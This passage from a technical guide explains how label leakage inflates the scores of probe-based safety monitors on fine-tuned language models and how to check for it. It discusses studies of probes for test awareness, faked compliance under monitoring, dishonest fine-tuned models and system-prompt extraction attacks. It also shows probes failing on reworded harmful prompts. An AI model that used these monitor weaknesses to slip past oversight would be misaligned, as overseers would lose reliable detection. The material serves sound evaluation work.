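### Another method called nested cross-validation

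Bates and colleagues use the name "nested cross-validation" for a different method that puts a confidence interval around a cross-validated error. Their inner loop is not used to choose settings.

In cross-validation, the errors on individual examples are not independent, because each example also helps train the models tested on the other folds. The usual confidence interval ignores this dependence. In a simulation with 90 examples and 1,000 features, intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to meet that target. The usual interval may also be too narrow for a probe trained on 1,000 prompts with 4,096 activations each, since it too has more inputs than examples.

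To find the right width for their intervals, Bates and colleagues set one fold aside and cross-validate on the rest. They then train a model on the rest and measure its error on the held-out fold. They square the difference between the two errors and subtract the part due to the small size of that fold. They average the result over every fold and 200 random divisions of the data to estimate how far off cross-validation tends to be. In a simulation much like the first, their intervals missed the true error 13% of the time, compared with 28% for the usual intervals.

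This method takes about 1,000 times as many model fits as ordinary cross-validation. Logistic regression on a small example took ten seconds on a personal computer, so the method is feasible for a probe on a frozen model. For a pipeline with five fine-tuning runs, it would take about 5,000 fine-tuning runs. A paper that reports "nested cross-validation" should say which method it used, because the interval from this method does not correct for choosing the best layer.

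### When fine-tuning is too expensive to repeat

Developers of large models may object that fine-tuning 25 times is too expensive. Cawley and Talbot answered a similar objection in 2010. Researchers had adopted the median-settings compromise in 2001 because full tuning was too slow on the workstations of the time, but by 2010 a single workstation could run all of Cawley and Talbot's experiments. That answer doesn't help someone fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters today, but only nesting requires so many runs, and a clean test without it can take just one. For expensive deep networks, Baygin and colleagues suggest one split that keeps groups whole, with a few random seeds.

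The counts below are for 32 layers and, where cross-validation is nested, five outer and four inner folds. They exclude any final retraining for deployment.

| Design | Fine-tuning runs | Probe fits | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full nesting | 25 | 645 | The whole procedure, on average |
| Five folds, layer fixed in advance | 5 | 5 | The whole procedure, on average |
| Single split into training, validation and test sets | 1 | 32 | The monitor tested |
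| Fine-tuning and probe on separate prompts, nesting only the probe | 1 | 645 | The probe procedure, for this one fine-tuned model |
| Probe on the base model, nested | 0 | 645 | The whole procedure, on average |

Fixing the layer in advance saves 20 runs because it removes the inner loop. In the fourth design, the developer fine-tunes on one set of groups and runs nested cross-validation for the probe on groups not used in fine-tuning. She can then choose among layers freely, but the score does not measure how much the result would change with another fine-tuning run.

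The accuracy estimate will be misleading if a developer takes the shortcut of fine-tuning once on all 1,000 prompts and nesting only the 645 probe fits. The procedure looks rigorous, but the model has already learned the labels in every outer fold.

In the coin-flip example, that leak added 0.26 to the AUROC, far more than the 0.04 from choosing the best of 32 layers. A developer who can do only one fine-tuning run should first make sure that it uses none of the test prompts or their near-copies. Her second priority should be to reserve validation prompts for choosing the layer. If she has too few labels for that, she can pick a middle layer before looking at any results.

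## Checking a finished monitor for leakage

Even a careful developer can overlook a leak, and someone judging a published score often can't see how it came about. Several checks can find a leak after the developer has finished the monitor. The table lists them from strongest to weakest:

| Check | Extra fine-tuning runs | What a bad result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using or withholding examples at random | One, or none if planned in advance | A leak and its size | Labels the model learned before that run |
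| Shuffling labels before the first stage | One | A leak in some step after the shuffle | The size of the leak, and labels in a model someone else trained |
| Testing on newly written cases | None | The score does not hold for new cases | Whether a leak caused the drop |
| Comparing seen with unseen data | None | A possible leak | Other differences between the two sets |
| Comparing base and fine-tuned models | None | A gain worth investigating | Whether the gain is real |
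| Shuffling labels before the probe only | None | A fault in the second stage | Any leak in the first stage |

The check in the last row is popular because it takes minutes, but it can't detect the leak that staged monitors are most prone to.

### Shuffling the labels

A shuffled-label check, in which a developer shuffles the labels, retrains the probe and confirms that its score falls to chance, can miss this kind of leakage. In the coin-flip example, a probe cross-validated on the regression's 1,000 fitted values has an AUROC of 0.76 only because of leakage. If the developer shuffles the labels and repeats the cross-validation on the same fitted values, each value still reflects the label the regression was fitted to, but it is now paired with a label from another example. The AUROC drops to about 0.5, and she wrongly concludes that the 0.76 was real.

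To expose the leak, she has to shuffle the labels before the first stage and refit everything. The regression then fits the shuffled labels as closely as it fitted the original ones, and the AUROC is 0.76 again. Without leakage, the AUROC on 1,000 random labels would fall roughly between 0.46 and 0.54, so a single shuffle is enough to reveal a leak this large.

For a fine-tuned language model, this check requires one more fine-tuning run, on random labels, with the same number of training steps as the original. If the developer instead ends the run when validation accuracy stops improving, it may end almost immediately, because random labels have no pattern that generalises to the validation data. The model would then have memorised little, and the check would miss the leak.

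She should also shuffle whole groups, so all rewordings of a prompt get the same new label. If she shuffles prompt by prompt, a test prompt's near-copies in the training data no longer share its label, and the check misses any leak through them. She has to shuffle before the first use of the labels listed in the label-use table. If another company trained the reward model on the same labels, the developer can't shuffle them there, and a score of 0.5 doesn't show whether labels leaked at that stage.

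The shuffled score doesn't measure how much the leak adds to the real score. Suppose the 200 inputs in the example did carry information about the labels, and the best possible linear score had an AUROC of 0.88. If the inputs follow a normal distribution within each class, the leaky cross-validation would give about 0.93, and the same regression would score about 0.82 on new examples. The leak would add 0.11 to the real score, although the shuffled score is 0.26 above chance.

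Shuffling just before the probe is still a good way to find faults in the second stage, such as using all the labels to select neurons. *PRISM* (2026), a set of checks for probes that is unrelated to the robot-safety probe of the same name, analyses another such fault. Researchers sometimes subtract each class's average activation from its examples to remove a known difference between the classes. If they compute the averages on all the data, every test example has contributed to the average of its own class, and the subtraction pushes it towards the other class. For labels unrelated to the activations, and a probe that picks the class with the nearer average, the paper derives

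AUROC ≈ Φ(−(1 − t/n) × √(2d / (2 + (2t − 1)(1 − t/n)))),

where n is the number of examples per class, t is the number per class in each test fold, and d is the effective number of dimensions in which the activations vary. With 500 examples per class, five folds and 20 effective dimensions, the AUROC is about 0.35. A shuffled score well below 0.5 is therefore a warning too.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) shuffled labels at the probe stage in *The Model's Tell*, a study of a different kind of leakage, in which attackers trick a chatbot into revealing confidential text such as its hidden instructions. Their detector adds a sentence like "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt" to the input and measures the probability the model assigns to each word. A very small network turns these probabilities into a risk score. Across 11 released models, the AUROC was at least 0.94 even when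 both the attacks and the confidential texts were new. With shuffled labels, it was between 0.50 and 0.53 in every setting.

Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence against both memorisation and contamination in the evaluation. The shuffled-label control can't rule out contamination in an earlier stage, but their conclusion is probably right because they did not fine-tune the models on the attack labels, and they kept 30% of the attack templates and 30% of the confidential texts out of the probe's training data. That split is better evidence than the shuffle because it can reveal dependence on particular templates, which shuffling individual labels would not. For example, a variant that read the end of the user's input instead of the added sentence had an AUROC of 0.954 on Llama-3.1-8B with familiar attack templates and 0.611 with new ones.

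### Using or withholding examples at random

The most reliable check is an experiment that randomly chooses which examples the first stage trains on. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) developed this design in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* to measure how much a model reveals about its training data. They flip a fair coin for each of many examples to decide whether to include it, train the model once, and then try to guess from the model which ones were included. They prove that many independent coin flips in one run are nearly as informative as many separate runs.

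A developer can adapt the design to measure a leak:

1. Put related prompts in groups, and flip a coin for each group to decide whether to use or withhold it.
2. Fine-tune the base model on the used groups only.
3. Divide each half into five folds, keeping groups whole. Train a probe on four folds of the used half, then score the fifth fold and one fold of the withheld half. Repeat this for every fold.
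4. Compare the average AUROC on the two halves.

The same probes score both halves, and no probe was trained on the examples it scores. Apart from their role in the fine-tuning, the halves differ only by chance, so a gap too large to be chance comes from the fine-tuning.

Suppose she has 2,000 independent prompts, 1,000 of them harmful, and the coin flips put about 1,000 prompts in each half. The AUROC is 0.94 on the used half and 0.88 on the withheld half, so the fair score for this monitor is 0.88. The standard errors are about 0.008 and 0.011, so the gap of 0.06 has a standard error of about 0.014. With 95% confidence, the leak adds between 0.03 and 0.09 to the AUROC.

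The number of prompts she needs depends mainly on the smallest leak she wants to find. The figures below assume a true AUROC of 0.85, equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and an 80% chance of detecting the leak at the usual 5% significance level:

| Amount the leak adds to the AUROC | Independent prompts needed in each half |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 160 |
| 0.05 | 800 |
| 0.02 | 5,500 |

A developer with 300 independent prompts can therefore find a serious leak but can't rule out a moderate one.

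Fine-tuning on half the data also changes the size of the leak. In the coin-flip example, the regression would have 200 inputs for 500 examples, so h would rise from 0.2 to 0.4. The AUROC would be 0.88 on the used half and 0.50 on the withheld half, a gap of 0.38 instead of the original 0.26. Withholding only a fifth of the examples would reduce the gap to 0.29, but the comparison would be less precise because the withheld part is small.

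Bordt and colleagues used a similar design in their contamination experiments, withholding 10,000 benchmark questions. A model with 774 million parameters correctly answered 64.8% of the questions inserted into its training data four times, compared with 49.2% of the withheld ones. In preliminary runs, inserting each question once often produced gaps of only one or two points, about the margin of error. All the common benchmarks they examined contained near-duplicates or questions that gave away the answers to others, so they filtered these out first. Otherwise, the training data would have partly revealed the withheld questions, making the gap too small.

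The check detects leakage only from the stage in which the developer randomised the examples. If the base model had already learned all 2,000 labels, that leakage would raise the scores on both halves and would not show up in the gap between them.

A developer can also test for leakage by adding prompts with random labels. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method in which auditors add training examples with coin-flip labels, so that nobody can guess the labels better than half the time without information from the model. The developer could add 400 such prompts to the fine-tuning data and train the probe on other examples. If the probe's AUROC on the 400 prompts is above about 0.56, the model has probably memorised some of their labels. She should do this on a copy of the monitor, because wrong labels could make the real one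 worse.

Kalemaj and colleagues propose a method for auditing models that can't be retrained. After training, the auditor takes each training example and shows an attacker either its real label or one generated by another model, such as an earlier version of the audited model. If the attacker can use the audited model to tell real labels from generated ones, the model has probably memorised labels. The generated labels have to be realistic, or the attacker could spot them without using the model. The method suits labels that are hard to predict, such as whether someone will click on an advertisement. For plainly harmful prompts, the generated label would nearly always match the real one, so there would be little to compare.

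### Checks without retraining

An outsider usually can't randomise which examples the first stage trains on, but may know some that it trained on and some that it didn't. A natural check is to compare the monitor's scores on the two sets, though the sets may also differ in other ways. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, compare this to an observational study in medicine rather than a randomised trial. In their example, an auditor treats books published before 2020 as training data and books published after 2023 as unseen. A classifier could tell the two sets apart by vocabulary and topic, even if the model had memorised nothing.

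*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) warns against assembling a comparison set afterwards for the same reason. Such a comparison is sound evidence only if the training examples were picked at random from a known set of candidates. Cebere and colleagues instead correct for differences between the training and comparison sets by estimating each example's propensity score, the chance that an example with its features belongs to the training set. The correction works only if the two sets overlap enough in their features. If every seen prompt comes from one website and every unseen prompt from another, no adjustment can separate the effect of leakage from the effect of the source.

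A developer who has the base model can make a simpler correction. Suppose a probe on the fine-tuned model has an AUROC of 0.95 on seen prompts and 0.86 on unseen ones, while a probe on the base model has 0.84 and 0.81. The base model learned from neither set, so its gap of 0.03 suggests that the seen prompts are easier. Subtracting this from the fine-tuned model's gap of 0.09 leaves about 0.06 attributable to the leak. The subtraction is approximate because gaps shrink as scores approach 1.

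Comparing the base and fine-tuned models only on seen examples is a much weaker check for leakage, because real learning and memorised labels can both raise the score. In the video-quality systems, most of the apparent gain from fine-tuning disappeared in the clean reruns.

The model can't have trained on newly written cases, but they may be harder than the old ones. The developer can make a difference in difficulty less likely by having the same people write the new cases under the same instructions. If the score stays about the same, a large leak is unlikely. If it falls, she can run the same comparison with a probe trained on the base model, where a similar fall would point to harder cases rather than memorised labels. With 250 new cases and a true AUROC of 0.90, the standard error is about 0.02, so only a fall of roughly 0.04 or more would be distinguishable from sampling noise.

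Counting overlaps between the training and test examples in the released data is useful before running any of these tests. *PRISM* did this for a published probe by Abdelnabi and Salem that detects when a model's written reasoning shows awareness of being tested. In a split rebuilt from the released code, 194 of the 685 positive test examples also appeared word for word in the training data. Of all 1,370 test examples, 676 had another version of the same prompt in the training data.

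The probe's published accuracy was 95.1%. A simple classifier that counts words reached 96.5% on the rebuilt split and 96.0% on a split without duplicates or separated partners. The overlaps therefore don't explain the word counter's accuracy, which depends on words such as "test" and "hypothetical". They could still have inflated the probe's score, which can only be checked by rerunning the probe on the clean split.

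### Models fine-tuned on wrong answers

One recent study ran most of the checks in the table, and its results show how hard they can be to interpret. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, made two versions of each of five open models with between 1.4 and 9 billion parameters. One version trained on correct answers to questions from TruthfulQA, and the other on plausible wrong answers. A linear probe then tried to tell the "honest" version's activations from the "dishonest" version's. The main results were:

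| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Models before fine-tuning | 0.72–0.84 |
| Fine-tuned models | 0.9997–1.0 |
| Fine-tuned models, shuffled labels | 0.495–0.500 |
| Fine-tuned models, questions from MMLU | 0.91–1.0 |
| Fine-tuned models, reworded TruthfulQA questions | 0.52–0.59 |
| Two models fine-tuned on data unrelated to honesty | 0.99–1.0 |

In the first two rows, fine-tuning raised the score to nearly 1 on questions from the training data, which looks like label leakage. But all the "honest" activations came from one model and all the "dishonest" ones from another, so a probe could score 1.0 by distinguishing the two models, without any memorised labels.

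The last row shows that this is easy. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more models on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could tell them apart almost perfectly from the first layer. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found similar traces in 33 models fine-tuned on narrow topics. The average difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and its base model's often revealed the topic, even on the first few words of unrelated web text. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the effect.

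Recognising the model would also explain the high scores on MMLU, where memorised TruthfulQA labels could not help much because the fine-tuning data did not include MMLU questions. Zolfaghari argues that the honesty signal is largely separate from the traces of fine-tuning, because the probe directions for the two tasks barely overlap. But we would also expect little overlap if each pair of fine-tuned models differed in its own way.

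The result on reworded questions is harder to explain. If the probe recognised the model, rewording should have made little difference. Memorised labels tied to exact wording could explain the drop, but not the success on MMLU. Zolfaghari had lost the original computing environment, so the models in the rewording test may have been fine-tuned with different settings. If the probe's direction came from one pair of models and the activations from another, a score near chance would be unsurprising. With 106 questions at each level of rewording, a score of 0.55 is not clearly different from chance.

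Shuffling the labels doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Zolfaghari shuffled them after computing the activations, which gives a score near 0.5 whether the probe had used honesty, memorised labels or the identity of the model. The study's conclusion that the shuffle rules out label artefacts is therefore too strong.

Zolfaghari also found a leak between folds after scores in the control with unrelated data came suspiciously close to 1. Identical or nearly identical activations, which short or formulaic answers can produce, appeared on both sides of the split. Keeping duplicates in the same fold fixed this, and the reported results use the corrected split. The control still scored 0.99 to 1.0, so the duplicates were not the main cause of the high scores.

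Running both models on the correct and the wrong answers would separate the explanations. The probe would then have to predict whether an answer is correct, because identifying which model produced the activations would no longer help. Withholding a random half of the questions from fine-tuning would show how much of the remaining score comes from memorised labels.

A label can coincide with the prompt in the same way. *PRISM* trained probes to distinguish a model's compliant answers under a prompt announcing monitoring from those under a prompt promising privacy. The AUROC was 0.96 on a Llama model and 0.99 on a Qwen model. The probes were probably detecting which prompt the model had been given rather than faked compliance, since the same procedure scored 1.00 on refusals, which can't be faked compliance.

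### Leakage and changes of distribution

A monitor may also do badly on new data because the data are different. To tell this apart from a leak, a developer needs scores for four kinds of examples. The figures here are for an imaginary staged monitor:

| | Same source as the probe's training data | Different source |
|---|---|---|
| Seen by the first stage | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Unseen by the first stage | 0.91 | 0.74 |

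Leakage accounts for 0.06 of the 0.23 drop from the reported 0.97 to the 0.74 on new data, as the first column shows. The other 0.17 is the drop between sources among unseen examples, and it would remain after the developer fixed the leak. If she compared only the 0.97 with the 0.74, she might blame the whole drop on leakage. She can fill in the top right cell if the first stage trained on a source that the probe did not.

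In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) report real results for the bottom row. They trained probes on seven released models to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, using one public dataset of each kind. Accuracy was 98.8% to 100% on held-out prompts from the same datasets. On two other collections of harmful prompts, the probes detected only 0% to 43%. They classified 79% to 95% of new harmless prompts correctly, so they mostly failed by classifying unfamiliar harmful prompts as harmless.

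Label leakage is an unlikely explanation, because Wang and colleagues did not fine-tune the models on the probes' labels. The effect was also much the same without safety training. Across three models, probes on the base versions caught 33% to 47% of one new collection of harmful examples, and probes on the instruction-tuned versions caught 34% to 43%. A simple classifier based on word counts, which has no earlier training stage, was 84% to 100% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets.

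Further tests suggest that the probes had learned typical phrasing. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in the prompts with harmless content but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly called only 8% to 37% of these prompts harmless. When GPT-4o also reworded the prompts, accuracy rose to 83–100% in the reported cases.

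A developer can correct for a leak by testing on unseen examples from the same source, but a probe that has learned phrasing needs more varied training data. Testing the probes in this study on a random split of one dataset would have given a fair score for that dataset but would not have revealed their failure on other data.

Processing errors can look like either problem. When *PRISM* paired one run's activations with another run's labels, a probe's AUROC was 0.425, compared with 0.69 when they matched. Only 93 of the 1,500 responses were the same in both runs. Storing a hash (a short code computed from the text) with each response prevents this mistake. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, a duplicated marker at the start of the text left a probe on a Mistral model at chance, and removing the duplicate changed both the score and the choice of layer. A developer who sees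 a large drop on new data should first check that she processed both sets the same way.

### What to report and correct

After finding a leak, the developer should do the following:

1. Report the original score and the score on unseen examples together, with the number of examples and a confidence interval for each. If she has no unseen examples, she should describe the accuracy as unknown. The leaky score is not even a safe upper limit, since some leaks lower it.
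2. State which step used the test labels, how many test examples it affected, and how she found the leak. Anyone who built on the same fine-tuned model or data split can then check their own results.
3. Retrain the probe or combiner if it learned from seen examples. If the leak affected only the test, the monitor can stay as it is.
4. Set the threshold again on harmless examples that no stage has used, and measure the detection rate at that threshold. For a monitor already in use, this comes first, because the operator may be missing attacks that the reported score suggested it would catch.
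5. Repeat any comparison that relied on the leaky score, such as the choice between a base and a fine-tuned model. The leak may have favoured one option.
6. Test the corrected monitor on fresh examples if she used the unseen ones to decide what to change.

Anyone who reports that a check found no leak should also report how large a leak it could have missed. With 1,000 prompts in each half and an AUROC of 0.88 on both, the 95% interval for the gap between them would run from about −0.03 to 0.03, so the check couldn't rule out a leak that added 0.02 to the AUROC.
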